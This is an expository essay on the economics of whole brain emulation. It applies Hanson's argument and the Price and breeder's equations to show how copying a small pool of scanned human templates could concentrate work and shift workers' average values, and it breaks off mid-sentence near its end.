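# Clonal selection among a small pool of human brain templates

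## Why might a few scanned people supply most emulated workers?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail and run a computer model of its cells and connections. If the model were accurate enough, it would talk, remember and work as the scanned person would. Nobody has built such a working model, which researchers call an *emulation*. The idea interests economists because software, unlike a person, can be copied by anyone who has the file. An employer who wanted a thousand more good accountants could copy one good accountant a thousand times.

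Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that copies of a few dozen or a few hundred people would do most of the jobs in the economy. The copies would have those people's values as well as their skills, so most working minds would share their tastes for leisure and attitudes to risk. Competition would then favour some of the copied people over others. Plant breeders and immunologists call this kind of process clonal selection, in which types reproduce by copying and selection changes which types are common.

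### From one brain to a clan

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared brain emulation to porting a program to a new computer. (He wrote "upload" then and "em" later; both words mean an emulation.) He explained the comparison in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants an old program on a new machine can either study how it works and rewrite it, or write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged. Brain emulation would be like writing the emulator. Engineers would need good models of small parts, such as neurons and the synapses through which neurons signal to each other, and a record of how the parts connect and what state each is in. They would not need to understand how all those parts together produce a lawyer's skills, for example.

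The scan yields a *template*, the stored brain state of one scanned person. Loading it onto a computer produces a copy. Two copies start out identical, then diverge as they have different experiences. A copy can also be copied. For example, she might spend ten years learning patent law and then agree to a thousand duplicates of her trained self. A person's *clan* is all the copies descended from their scan, including copies of copies. The *pool* is the set of templates available for copying.

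An emulation must do more than imitate a person convincingly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word for models that produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain. It contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the language model would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

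### Brain emulation in 2026

The largest brain mapped down to its individual connections belongs to a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the map in September, after a decade of work led by the Janelia Research Campus. The map covers the fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues was about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked the shapes of 104 neurons.

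A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a working model with 127,400 neurons, built on an earlier fly map, and notes that it heavily simplifies each neuron. After the release of the male map, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of them lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the maker of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had learned a single track and could not play others.

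In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that matches the human brain in neuron and synapse count, with 86 billion model neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its wiring does not copy any individual's brain. They used MRI scans to estimate how likely each small region is to connect to each other region, then generated the individual synapses at random. The neurons are simple and the connections never change, so the model holds no one's memories and cannot learn. Other groups have simulated fewer neurons in more detail. The mouse-cortex simulation that Dueweke describes in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* has almost ten million neurons and includes far more of their biophysics.

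Brain emulation currently needs better recordings more than better hardware or algorithms, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the 2025 report. The summary treats emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons as possible within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is a few decades away. All claims about emulated workers are therefore conditional, and the economics has to rely more on reasoning than on observation.

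### How copying would concentrate work

Hanson's 1994 argument starts with an emulated contract lawyer. Suppose somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would begin without the original's possessions, spouse or job, but she would have all of the original's training, so she could start earning at once without anyone having to raise her or put her through law school. She would need a computer, the power to run it, and enough beyond that to find life worth living. If contract lawyers earn comfortably more than this costs, a lender could buy the hardware and she could repay the loan from her wages. The lender would profit, the copy would be glad to exist, and the original might enjoy having her around.

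Copying continues for as long as it is profitable, and each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage. In Hanson's account, it hardly matters if most emulations refuse to take part. A few willing lawyers are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude on wages, because each can supply any number of copies. The wage falls to about the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept, which is close to her running costs if she wants little more than that. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their work even though the total number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of that total are copies of one woman.

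Near that floor, small differences in *output*, meaning what a copy produces for its running cost, determine whose copies multiply. Suppose copies of two lawyers, Anna and Ben, each cost $100 a day to run. Each of Anna's copies brings in $103 a day and each of Ben's brings in $101, so lenders fund both. Then competition lowers the price of legal work by 2%. Anna's copies now bring in $100.94 and Ben's $98.98, which is less than they cost to run, so lenders stop funding Ben's. An ordinary lawyer with a 2% edge might earn 2% more, since even the best lawyer has limited hours to sell. Copying removes that limit, so the copies of a lawyer with the same edge can take over all the legal work.

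A slightly slower lawyer who is content with less leisure, or who needs less comfort to find life worth living, may undercut a more gifted rival. Competition therefore selects for values as well as ability, and Hanson expected this to change the values of the emulated population quickly.

The same reasoning applies to trades in which no emulation is trained. If the wage in a trade exceeds an emulation's minimum by enough to cover the cost of learning the trade, a lender has reason to pay for a copy who will learn it. Hanson likened the result to the software business, where the first unit is expensive and the rest are nearly free. His later book, *The Age of Em*, comes with a one-line version in which training an emulation for a job and copying it a million times produces an army of workers. He allowed that sellers might charge well above the cost of a copy to recover what they spent on training,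 and that some clans might centralise their decisions about copying to protect their price. Either practice would keep wages above running costs for a time but would do little to spread the work over more people.

### How many people?

In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs if either scanning a brain cost far more than copying a scan, or computers were so cheap that even the earliest emulations ran very fast. In both cases, the people scanned first would have an advantage. Their emulations would gain experience sooner (at a hundred times human speed, a year's lead provides a century of practice) and cost less, and employers would already know what they could do, while hiring a newcomer would be riskier. Hanson added that political delay would increase this advantage, because computers would keep improving in the meantime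 and the first emulations would be cheap to run and copy from the start.

Current costs are consistent with the condition's requirement that scans be expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate that mapping a single mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced neurons. Automation is lowering costs quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per reconstructed neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron, or $86 billion at $1 a neuron. At prices near these, nobody would casually scan a second person when they could copy the first.

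The head start also has limits. Hanson thought that a mind might stop being able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, in which case owners would go back to younger backups and lose some of the accumulated lead. Cheaper scans also let lenders try more candidates. If one of them turned out 2% better than an incumbent such as Anna, she would start to face the same disadvantage that ruined Ben, although her experience and reputation might protect her for a long while.

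Hanson's later figures are larger. He told Horgan that most emulations would descend from "a few hundred humans", the ones most productive in the emulated economy. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, reports that he expects a few hundred people, perhaps as many as a thousand, most of them among the most productive on the planet. According to the reviewer, Hanson believes this number would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the economy needs.

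These estimates also differ in who would be in the pool. The first few dozen would be whoever happened to be scanned early. Hanson guessed that many might be cryonics patients, people who had arranged to have their bodies or brains frozen at death, because permission to dissect their brains might be easier to obtain. Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain, so willingness to undergo it would itself be an unusual trait. A pool of the few hundred most productive people is selected for productivity, and if productive people differ from others in what they value, some of the shift in values happens before anyone is copied. The 1994 figure is also a guess made as part of a scenario and isn't based on a model. It is safer to assume a range from dozens to a thousand people than to rely on any one number.

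### What the argument takes for granted

A few scanned people might supply most emulated workers mainly because copying is cheap and competition is unrestricted. Governments could remove the competition by banning emulation or restricting copies, and Hanson expected strong political pressure to do so. He thought a ban would only move the technology to another country or underground, and recommended taxing copies instead. A flat tax on every copy would raise costs equally for all clans and leave their ranking mostly unchanged. A cap on copies per person would directly spread the work among more clans, for as long as governments could enforce it.

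The nature of some jobs might help keep a few clans from taking all the work. Members of a large clan think alike, which Hanson counted as a handicap in trades that pay for creativity. In a trade like contract law, though, he saw an advantage in having many standardised workers with a shared reputation. He expected human janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations without good bodies would compete poorly for physical work. Emulations would also need time to learn most jobs from co-workers, who at first would be ordinary humans working at ordinary speed. The last two obstacles look temporary. Demand for varied minds could last, but it is hard to say how many clans it would support, since a few hundred people already differ a great deal from one another and their copies could train for different trades.

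Hanson also assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, so human minds would still be worth hiring. That order looks doubtful in 2026, because AI systems do much skilled office work and nobody can emulate a fly's brain. If AI comes first, the argument applies only to work that people still want human minds to do.

The remaining assumption is that people will continue to understand emulated minds too poorly to redesign them. An engineer can then run, copy or delete a mind but cannot write a better one. Hanson expected this to end eventually, as people learned to merge copies or split off parts of minds, and he thought it particularly hard to project anything beyond that point. Until then, the available minds differ only in the ways the scanned people differed and in what their copies have since experienced.

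This makes it possible to ask about values with some precision. Give each template a *value score*, a number for how strongly that person holds one value, such as love of leisure, in standard deviations of the human population. If template $k$ has score $v_k$ and its clan makes up a share $p_k$ of the workforce, and if copies keep their template's values, the average score is

$$\bar{v} = \sum_k p_k v_k .$$

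Suppose the pool holds two people, a leisure-lover with a score of +1 and another person with a score of −1. If their clans are equal in size, the average is 0. If the leisure-lover's clan shrinks to a tenth of the workforce, the average drops to −0.8, even though no individual cares less about leisure than before. A change in the average that comes only from changes in the shares of existing types is called *sorting*. Without *new variation*, meaning copyable differences that were absent from the starting pool, competition can only sort. How far could sorting alone move the values of a workforce descended from a few dozen people, or from a thousand?

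## How does the breeder's equation apply to copied minds?

The breeder's equation is the standard way to forecast how much a trait will improve after a generation of selective breeding. If a dairy farmer breeds only from the best cows, the equation predicts how much more milk their daughters will give. It multiplies how far the chosen parents exceed the average by the fraction of that advantage they pass on. The same equation works for emulations if the "parents" are the templates that employers and lenders choose to copy, and a "generation" is one round of copying. The fraction is higher for emulations because copies receive much more from their template than a calf does from a cow. But copying lacks the process that lets cattle breeders keep improving a herd for decades.

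### Separating sorting from everything else

The breeder's equation is a special case of an identity that the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. In *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written around 1971 and published after his death, Price (1995) looked for a definition of selection that would cover chemistry and commerce as well as genetics. His simplest example is a row of flasks holding solutions of different strengths. Someone pours some of each solution into its own beaker. If they pour more from the strong flasks, the liquid in the beakers is stronger on average than the liquid in the flasks was, although no solution has become stronger. In the same way, making more copies of the templates that score high on a trait raises the workforce's average for that trait, although no template has changed.

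To put this in symbols, let template $k$ have share $p_k$ of the workforce and value score $v_k$, as before. Let $w_k$ be its growth factor, the number of copies in the next round for each copy in this one, and let $\bar{w}$ be the average growth factor across the workforce. The template's share in the next round is

$$p'_k = p_k \frac{w_k}{\bar{w}} .$$

The copies might also differ from their template, so let $\Delta v_k$ be the average difference between the score of template $k$'s new copies and $v_k$. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, shows in a few lines of algebra that the workforce's average score changes by

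$$\Delta \bar{v} = \sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\, v_k + \sum_k p'_k\, \Delta v_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, v)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\, \Delta v)}{\bar{w}} .$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, v)$, measures how far growth and value scores rise and fall together. It is the average, over the workforce, of each copy's deviation from the mean growth factor times its deviation from the mean score. This part of the equation is sorting. The part with $\Delta v$ is change in transmission, and Frank stresses that it contains absolutely everything else that could alter the descendants. Employers who start every new copy from the same stored file make $\Delta v_k$ zero, which leaves only the covariance. (Changes that copies acquire on the job and then pass to copies of their own would make it nonzero again.)

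Consider three templates that each supply a third of the workforce. Dora has a leisure score of 0.6 and a growth factor of 1.00, so her clan stays the same size. Emil has a score of 0.5 and a growth factor of 1.05, and Faye has 0.2 and 1.10. The average score starts at 0.433. The covariance between growth and score is −0.00667, and dividing it by the average growth factor of 1.05 gives a change of −0.0063, so the average after one round is 0.427. If the growth factors stay the same, the workforce develops like this:

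| Round | Dora's share | Emil's share | Faye's share | Average leisure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.433 |
| 1 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% | 0.427 |
| 10 | 19.1% | 31.2% | 49.7% | 0.370 |
| 20 | 9.6% | 25.6% | 64.8% | 0.315 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 90.4% | 0.230 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.0% | 0.203 |

Emil's clan multiplies more than elevenfold in fifty rounds but still drops from a third of the workforce to under a tenth, because a clan's share depends only on its growth relative to the others. If a recession halved all three growth factors, the shares would be the same. The average can never fall below 0.2, which is Faye's score and the lowest in the pool.

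The floor depends on keeping the pool closed. Frank gives a version of the equation, which he credits to Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, that allows for newcomers with no ancestors in the earlier population. If newcomers make up a fraction $n$ of the next round, the total change is $1 - n$ times the ordinary change, plus $n$ times the newcomers' average minus the old average. Suppose a tenth of the workers in round one came from freshly scanned people with an average leisure score of 0.9. The average would rise to 0.474 instead of falling to 0.427, so even a small share of new scans could outweigh sorting this slow.

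### From a good result to a good template

The growth factors in the example were given. Critics have called the Price equation a tautology that predicts nothing, and Frank agrees that it is an identity. It describes what happened to two populations, and can be used to forecast only when someone adds assumptions about who will reproduce. For emulations, the natural assumption is that lenders test candidates and copy those with the best results. Test results depend on skill but also on luck, which is not stored in the template.

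Suppose a lender tests 100 emulated lawyers for a month. They complete 100 contracts on average, and the best ten complete 120. The *selection differential*, $S$, is the average of those chosen for copying minus the average of all candidates, here 20 contracts. Write each lawyer's measured output as $y = g + e$, where $g$ is the lasting part, which any copy of that lawyer would share, and $e$ is that month's luck, such as a run of easy contracts. If luck is unrelated to skill, the straight line that best predicts $g$ from $y$ has the slope

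$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} ,$$

which is the share of the variance in measured output that comes from lasting differences. A lawyer who beat the average by 20 contracts can expect to beat it by $20b$ next time. Averaging this over everyone chosen gives the *response*, $R$, the change in the population average from one round of copying to the next:

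$$R = bS .$$

If 60% of the variance is lasting, fresh copies of the best ten lawyers will complete 112 contracts on average, down from the 120 they averaged when they were chosen. In biology the slope is the heritability, $h^2$, and the formula becomes $R = h^2 S$. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, finds elements of the formula in Karl Pearson's work of 1903 and credits Lush with popularising it in 1937.

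Frank derives the same result from the Price equation. If growth factors are scaled to average 1, the selection differential equals the covariance between growth and measured output, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, y)$. The transmission term is $-\mathrm{Cov}(w, e)$, because the new copies do not inherit the luck that helped their template get selected. The two sum to $\mathrm{Cov}(w, g)$. The transmission term is therefore zero when the trait is a lasting value and negative when it is a score raised by luck.

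Some templates will have far more copies than others, so $S$ must weight each template by its number of copies. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example with five selected parents from a population with an average of 30 and a heritability of 0.3. The parents' unweighted average is 37, which gives $S = 7$ and a predicted response of 2.1. But the best parent, with a value of 45, had one offspring, while the two worst had five each. Weighting by offspring reduces $S$ to 4.7 and the response to 1.4. For emulations, an unweighted average of the chosen templates would more likely understate the response, since lenders want the most copies of the best worker.

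The derivation needs several conditions:

- **The relation between measured and lasting output must be a straight line.** Suppose that results above 130 contracts mostly come from one lucky client. A group of lawyers who all completed 120 would then make better templates than a group in which half completed 140 and half 100, although both groups have the same $S$.
- **The average must stay put when nobody selects.** If better software raises everyone's output between rounds, a lender could mistake the improvement for a response.
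- **The measurement must capture everything that decides who is copied.** *Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls this assumption troublesome, because breeders often get no warning that it has failed. If lenders also favour lawyers who are pleasant to deal with, a forecast from contracts alone will be wrong for any trait that goes with pleasantness. Output per running cost meets the condition by definition in a purely competitive market, but real lenders may have other motives.

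### What a copy inherits

The fraction that parents pass on depends on how they reproduce. A calf gets half of each parent's genes in a new combination. Some genes raise milk yield by about the same amount whatever other genes the cow has, and these effects reach the next generation reliably. Others raise it only in particular combinations, which sexual reproduction breaks up. Breeders therefore use narrow-sense heritability, $h^2$, the share of the trait's total variance that comes from genes' separate effects.

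A cutting from a poplar tree keeps the tree's whole combination of genes. For clones, the breeder's equation therefore uses broad-sense heritability, $H^2$, which counts all genetic effects, and becomes $R = H^2 S$. $H^2$ is at least as large as $h^2$, and *Short-term Changes in the Mean* concludes that a single round of selection moves clones at least as far as it moves a sexual population with the same variation.

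An emulated copy of a lawyer keeps her training and work habits as well as her genetic traits, whereas a biological clone would be a baby with her genes and no legal training. The right fraction for copies is therefore *repeatability*, $r$, the share of the variation in measured output that is due to lasting differences between templates, whatever caused them. Breeders use this quantity for animals and plants measured more than once. *Repeatability of traits evaluated in a split-plot or factorial experiment* describes it as including permanent environmental effects as well as genetic ones, and as the upper limit of broad-sense heritability.

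An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the variance in measured output is 100 units, of which separate gene effects account for 30, gene combinations for 10, lasting effects of upbringing and experience for 30, and luck for 30. The chosen parents exceed the average by 10.

| How the parents reproduce | What they pass on | Fraction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually | Separate gene effects | $h^2 = 0.3$ | 3 |
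| As biological clones | All gene effects | $H^2 = 0.4$ | 4 |
| As copied brains | All lasting differences | $r = 0.7$ | 7 |

Sorting therefore depends little on whether people's values come mostly from genes or from upbringing. If a person scanned at forty dislikes leisure because of a strict childhood, her copies will dislike it as much as if she had inherited the dislike.

Repeatability can be misleading when the lasting difference lies outside the template. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, reports that some biologists treat repeatability as a plain description of a dataset, while others want it to capture only differences that belong to the individual and call the rest pseudo-repeatability. The narrower reading is the useful one for emulations. If Anna's copies all work at a firm with wealthy clients, their results will be consistently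 good, and a statistician would find high repeatability. But a lender who copied Anna's template to work elsewhere would get only the part of the advantage that came from the template.

### Testing many copies

Luck is less of a problem for emulations than for cows, because a lender can test the same mind many times at once. If a lender runs $m$ copies of each candidate and averages their results, the lasting variance stays the same and the variance from luck shrinks to $1/m$ of what it was. The repeatability of the average is

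$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m - 1)\,r} .$$

Suppose one month's work by a single copy has a repeatability of only 0.2. Averaging over five copies raises this to 0.56, over 20 copies to 0.83, over 100 to 0.96, and over a thousand to 0.996. If the single-copy figure were 0.5, averaging over ten copies would raise it to 0.91.

*Short-term Changes in the Mean* simulates measuring 20 individuals five times each, with a repeatability of 0.2. One individual scored 57.9 on the first measurement, well above the average of 50, and made the top five, but averaged only 45.1 over all five measurements. Selecting on the averages replaced two of the top five and cut the selection differential from 11.2 to 5.4, because averages vary less than single scores. If the 20 had been templates, selecting on the averages would still have produced the larger response, about 3.0 ($0.56 \times 5.4$), compared with about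 2.2 ($0.2 \times 11.2$) from single measurements.

A breeder with a limited number of measurements can test fewer animals if she tests each one repeatedly. The same chapter describes a hypothetical breeder who can make 500 measurements and must keep at least 50 parents. If she measures 500 animals once, she can keep only the best tenth. If she measures 100 animals five times each, she must keep half of them, which makes the selection much weaker. A lender choosing among emulations would not face this tradeoff, at least while scans cost far more than copies, because the number of scans would fix the number of candidates and extra tests of each candidate would use only computer time.

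Some templates do well with one employer's work and badly with another's, and testing more copies in the same job doesn't reduce the error this causes. Plant breeders have the same problem with varieties that happen to suit a particular site. *Selection Response*, by Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, gives the formula they use, in which more plots at one site reduce random error, but only more sites reduce the error from varieties that suit a site. Suppose general ability accounts for 40 units of variance in lawyers' output, fit with a particular firm for 20, and luck for 40. Testing a thousand copies of each lawyer at one firm would give a repeatability of 0.67 for general ability. Spreading the same thousand over 20 firms would raise it to 0.97.

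Changed conditions can matter a great deal even when genes are identical. *Across-rotation genetic analysis and multitrait selection in a cloned cross* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 403 eucalyptus clones planted in southern China in 2006, with up to six trees of each. Over the first 15 years, clonal repeatability for growth was between 0.73 and 0.84. The researchers then felled the trees and let them regrow from the stumps. Repeatability for growth in this second crop was between 0.11 and 0.62, and the trees' volume after two and a half years was only very weakly correlated with their early volume in the first crop. A lender who picked templates for one kind of legal work might be similarly disappointed after the work changed.

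With enough copies in enough settings, $r_m$ is close to 1 and the response is almost equal to the selection differential. The lender then knows almost exactly how good each template is, and further testing adds little. The quality of the templates in the pool limits the next improvement.

### A value that nobody selects for

Lenders in this story want output and don't care about love of leisure, so leisure scores change only because they correlate with output. Price also gave an example of this. Gold is easier to see in a mineral sample than silver, so a prospector picks samples by their gold. If the two metals tend to occur together, the prospector's collection will also be rich in silver.

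Breeders call the change in the unselected trait a correlated response. To calculate it, it helps to have a measure of selection strength that can be compared between traits. The *selection intensity*, $i = S/\sigma_y$, is the selection differential in standard deviations of measured output. When scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best half gives an intensity of 0.80, the best tenth 1.75, and the best twentieth 2.06.

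The derivation takes two steps. The lasting part of output has standard deviation $\sigma_g = \sqrt{r}\,\sigma_y$, so the response in output is

$$R = rS = r\, i\, \sigma_y = i \sqrt{r}\, \sigma_g .$$

If the value score has a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$ among the templates and a correlation of $\rho$ with lasting output, then each unit of lasting output goes with a difference of $\rho\,\sigma_v/\sigma_g$ in the value score. Multiplying the two gives

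$$\Delta \bar{v} = \rho \times i \times \sqrt{r} \times \sigma_v .$$

This is the formula for correlated response in Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, with repeatability in place of heritability. Its four factors are:

- $\rho$, the correlation across templates between the value score and lasting output. It is negative if people who love leisure tend to produce less for their running cost.
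- $i$, the selection intensity, which depends on how few of the candidates the lenders copy.
- $\sqrt{r}$, the square root of the repeatability of whatever output measure the lenders use. Breeders call it the accuracy of selection. When lenders average over $m$ copies, $r_m$ takes the place of $r$.
- $\sigma_v$, the spread of value scores in the pool. It is 1 if the templates vary as much as humanity does, and less if the people scanned are unusually alike.

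Suppose that leisure scores have a correlation of −0.2 with lasting output, and that lenders copy the best tenth of a pool as varied as humanity. If they rely on a single test with a repeatability of 0.5, the average leisure score changes by $-0.2 \times 1.75 \times 0.71 \times 1$, or about −0.25 standard deviations. If they test 100 copies of each candidate, the change is −0.35. If they selected directly and accurately for dislike of leisure with the same intensity, it would be −1.75. When the correlation is modest, selection on output therefore changes a value much less than direct selection would, at least in a single round.

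Walsh describes a fruit-fly experiment with large correlated responses. The experimenters bred one line from the 25 of every 100 flies of each sex with the most abdominal bristles, and another from those with the fewest. After 25 generations, the lines averaged 33.4 and 2.4 abdominal bristles. They also averaged 26.4 and 12.8 bristles on the side of the thorax, although nobody had selected for those. Selecting on the thorax bristles in two more lines also changed the number of abdominal bristles. From the four responses, Walsh calculates a genetic correlation of 0.37 between the two traits.

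The correlation in the formula has to be between lasting differences. Temporary differences can make the chosen workers' values seem to have changed when their templates' values have not. A copy absorbed in an interesting case might produce more that month and also report on a questionnaire that she cares little for leisure. If lenders copy the month's best workers, the chosen group will have unusually low leisure scores, but new copies started from the stored templates will not share the mood and will score normally. Walsh notes that in animals, too, a correlation that comes only from the environment shifts the second trait among the selected parents but not among their offspring.

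It is also easy to count luck twice. Studies of employees usually report the correlation between a value and measured performance, which is already weaker than $\rho$ because measured performance includes luck. In the example, a true correlation of −0.2 would show up as about −0.14 on the single test. Putting −0.14 into the formula and multiplying by $\sqrt{r}$ again would underestimate the shift. Any estimate of $\Delta \bar{v}$ depends heavily on how large these correlations are among real workers, which is an empirical question.

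### How selection uses up variation

Choosing the best templates leaves a group that is more uniform than the pool it came from, so the next round has less to work with. Kung, in *How Much Genetic Variance Will Be Reduced Through Clonal Selection?*, calculated the loss in 1977 for foresters, who were growing plantations from cuttings and worried about relying on too few clones. If $V_g$ is the genetic variance among all the clones, the variance among the selected ones is

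$$V'_g = V_g \left[ 1 - i\, h^2 (i - c) \right] ,$$

where $c$ is the cutoff for selection, in standard deviations above the average, and $h^2$ is the heritability of whatever measurement the forester uses. The formula assumes a bell curve. For copied minds, repeatability replaces $h^2$ and the variance is that of lasting output.

For a forester or lender who keeps the best tenth, $i$ is 1.755 and $c$ is 1.282. With a repeatability of 0.5, the bracket comes to $1 - 1.755 \times 0.5 \times 0.473 = 0.58$, so 58% of the variance remains. With a repeatability of 1, 17% remains. Good testing makes the first round more effective but also uses up the variation faster. Kung applied the formula to a trial of 50 black walnut clones, in which the date of leafing depended almost entirely on the clone. Keeping half of the clones would have reduced the variance in that date from 24.9 to 9.5.

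Value scores lose much less variance than output does in the first round. By the same reasoning, the variance of a value with correlation $\rho$ to output shrinks by the factor $1 - \rho^2 r\, i (i - c)$. With a correlation of −0.2 and perfect testing, 97% of the variance in leisure scores would remain after lenders had kept only the best tenth. The chosen lawyers would all be about equally productive but would still disagree about leisure almost as much as everyone else. Lenders would then have little reason to prefer one of them to another, so the shift in values would slow down despite the remaining variation.

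Sexual reproduction repairs much of this kind of loss. Walsh gives an example in which the total variance is 100, heritability is 0.5, and selection removes half of the variance among the parents. The transmissible variance falls from 50 to 43.75 in the next generation, then to 41.8. If selection stopped after the first generation, reshuffling genes would restore half of the missing variance in each later generation. Among clones, the same selection would immediately cut the variance from 50 to 37.5, and it would stay there after selection stopped because clones do not exchange genes. Kung accordingly thought that concern about a narrow genetic base was justified for cuttings but mostly unfounded for seedlings.

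Copying a mind, like cloning, doesn't mix traits from two parents, so nobody can cross Anna with Faye to get a lawyer with Anna's judgment and Faye's stamina. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* predicts that selection among clones will be far less effective than sexual breeding over several generations, because it quickly removes variation that only mutation can replace.

### One round and many

The breeder's equation uses a population's variance and repeatability to predict its next average, but not its next variance. A breeder who wants a second forecast has to measure again or assume that little has changed. That assumption can be reasonable for several generations of cattle, because many genes each have a small effect and reshuffling them keeps restoring variety, but it can fail by the second round of selection in a pool of templates.

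In this example, the lasting output of a pool of 1,000 templates follows a bell curve. Lenders test enough copies to know each template's quality exactly, and they keep the best tenth in every round. The table compares the average output they would actually get with the equation's forecast when it is applied every round using the original pool's variance. Both are in standard deviations above the original average.

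| Round | Templates left | Forecast | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.51 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.26 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 7.02 | 3.24 |

The equation's first forecast is right, but its second overstates the average by a third, and by the fourth round it predicts an average that no worker reaches. Remeasuring the variance every round would only partly fix this, because the survivors come from the upper tail of the original distribution and no longer follow a bell curve.

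Values are also harder to forecast when few templates are left. With a correlation of −0.2, the single survivor in round three has an expected leisure score of −0.65. But output explains only 4% of the variance in leisure scores, so the survivor's score would vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.98. There is roughly a one in four chance that the most productive person in the pool, and therefore the entire workforce copied from that person, would love leisure more than the average human does. The average score of the 100 templates left after round one would vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of only about 0.1.

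The equation stays accurate for longer when selection is gentler. In the example of Dora, Emil and Faye, the average leisure score fell by 0.0063 in the first round. Repeating that step ten times gives 0.370, which is correct to three decimal places. After 20 rounds the repeated step gives 0.306, while the true figure is 0.315. After 50 rounds it gives 0.116, well below Faye's score of 0.2, which the average can never fall below. By then Faye's clan makes up 90% of the workforce and the true change has slowed to 0.0014 a round. The equation is reliable until the shares have changed substantially, which might take one round or a dozen.

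A long forecast requires the whole distribution of types, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out about the Price equation, which tracks only averages. Biologists can rarely list every genotype in a wild population. The owner of a few hundred stored templates could list them all, and if their growth factors stayed constant, template $k$'s share after $t$ rounds would simply be

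$$p_k(t) = \frac{p_k\, w_k^{\,t}}{\sum_j p_j\, w_j^{\,t}} .$$

In practice the growth factors would change with prices, jobs and rival clans, but the value scores on the list would stay fixed. Someone could therefore work out how far the average might move before the variation ran out, even without being able to predict which clans would win.

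## How far can the average move before the variation runs out?

Sorting can raise a workforce's average output only to the level of the best template in the pool. Once every worker is a copy of that template, there are no differences left to select. The average leisure score will usually stay well above the lowest score in the pool, because the most productive person is unlikely to be the one who cares least about leisure. The likely shift therefore depends on how productive the best template is and how closely values correlate with output.

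### The best of a random pool

Suppose a laboratory scans $n$ people at random and their lasting output follows a bell curve. Let $M_n$ be the expected output of the best of them, in standard deviations above the human average. If a value correlates with output at $\rho$, the best person's expected score on that value is $\rho M_n$. The table shows the expected scores for leisure, using the correlation of −0.2 from the earlier examples and a stronger one of −0.5.

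| People in the pool | Expected best, $M_n$ | Standard deviation of the best | Expected leisure score if $\rho = -0.2$ | Expected leisure score if $\rho = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | −0.31 | −0.77 |
| 36 | 2.12 | 0.48 | −0.42 | −1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 | −0.65 | −1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.30 | −0.77 | −1.93 |
| 8 billion | 6.41 | 0.19 | −1.28 | −3.21 |

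No exact formula for $M_n$ exists, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists precise values for pools of up to 200 and compares ways to estimate it for larger pools. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a short fitted formula, $(0.942 + 0.2069 \ln \ln n)^4$, that works for pools of up to 100 million. It gives 3.24 for 1,000 people.

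The best of 1,000 people is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. To see why, suppose the laboratory scans people one at a time. The 1,001st person has a 1 in 1,001 chance of beating everyone before them, and any improvement would probably be small. Between the 100th scan and the 1,000th, the laboratory would find a new best person only 2.3 times on average.

The margins are small because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average. For four standard deviations it is one in 32,000, for five it is one in 3.5 million, and for six it is one in a billion. The expected best can never exceed $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is 3.72 for 1,000 people, and doubling this bound would take a trillion people. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives a closer approximation for large pools:

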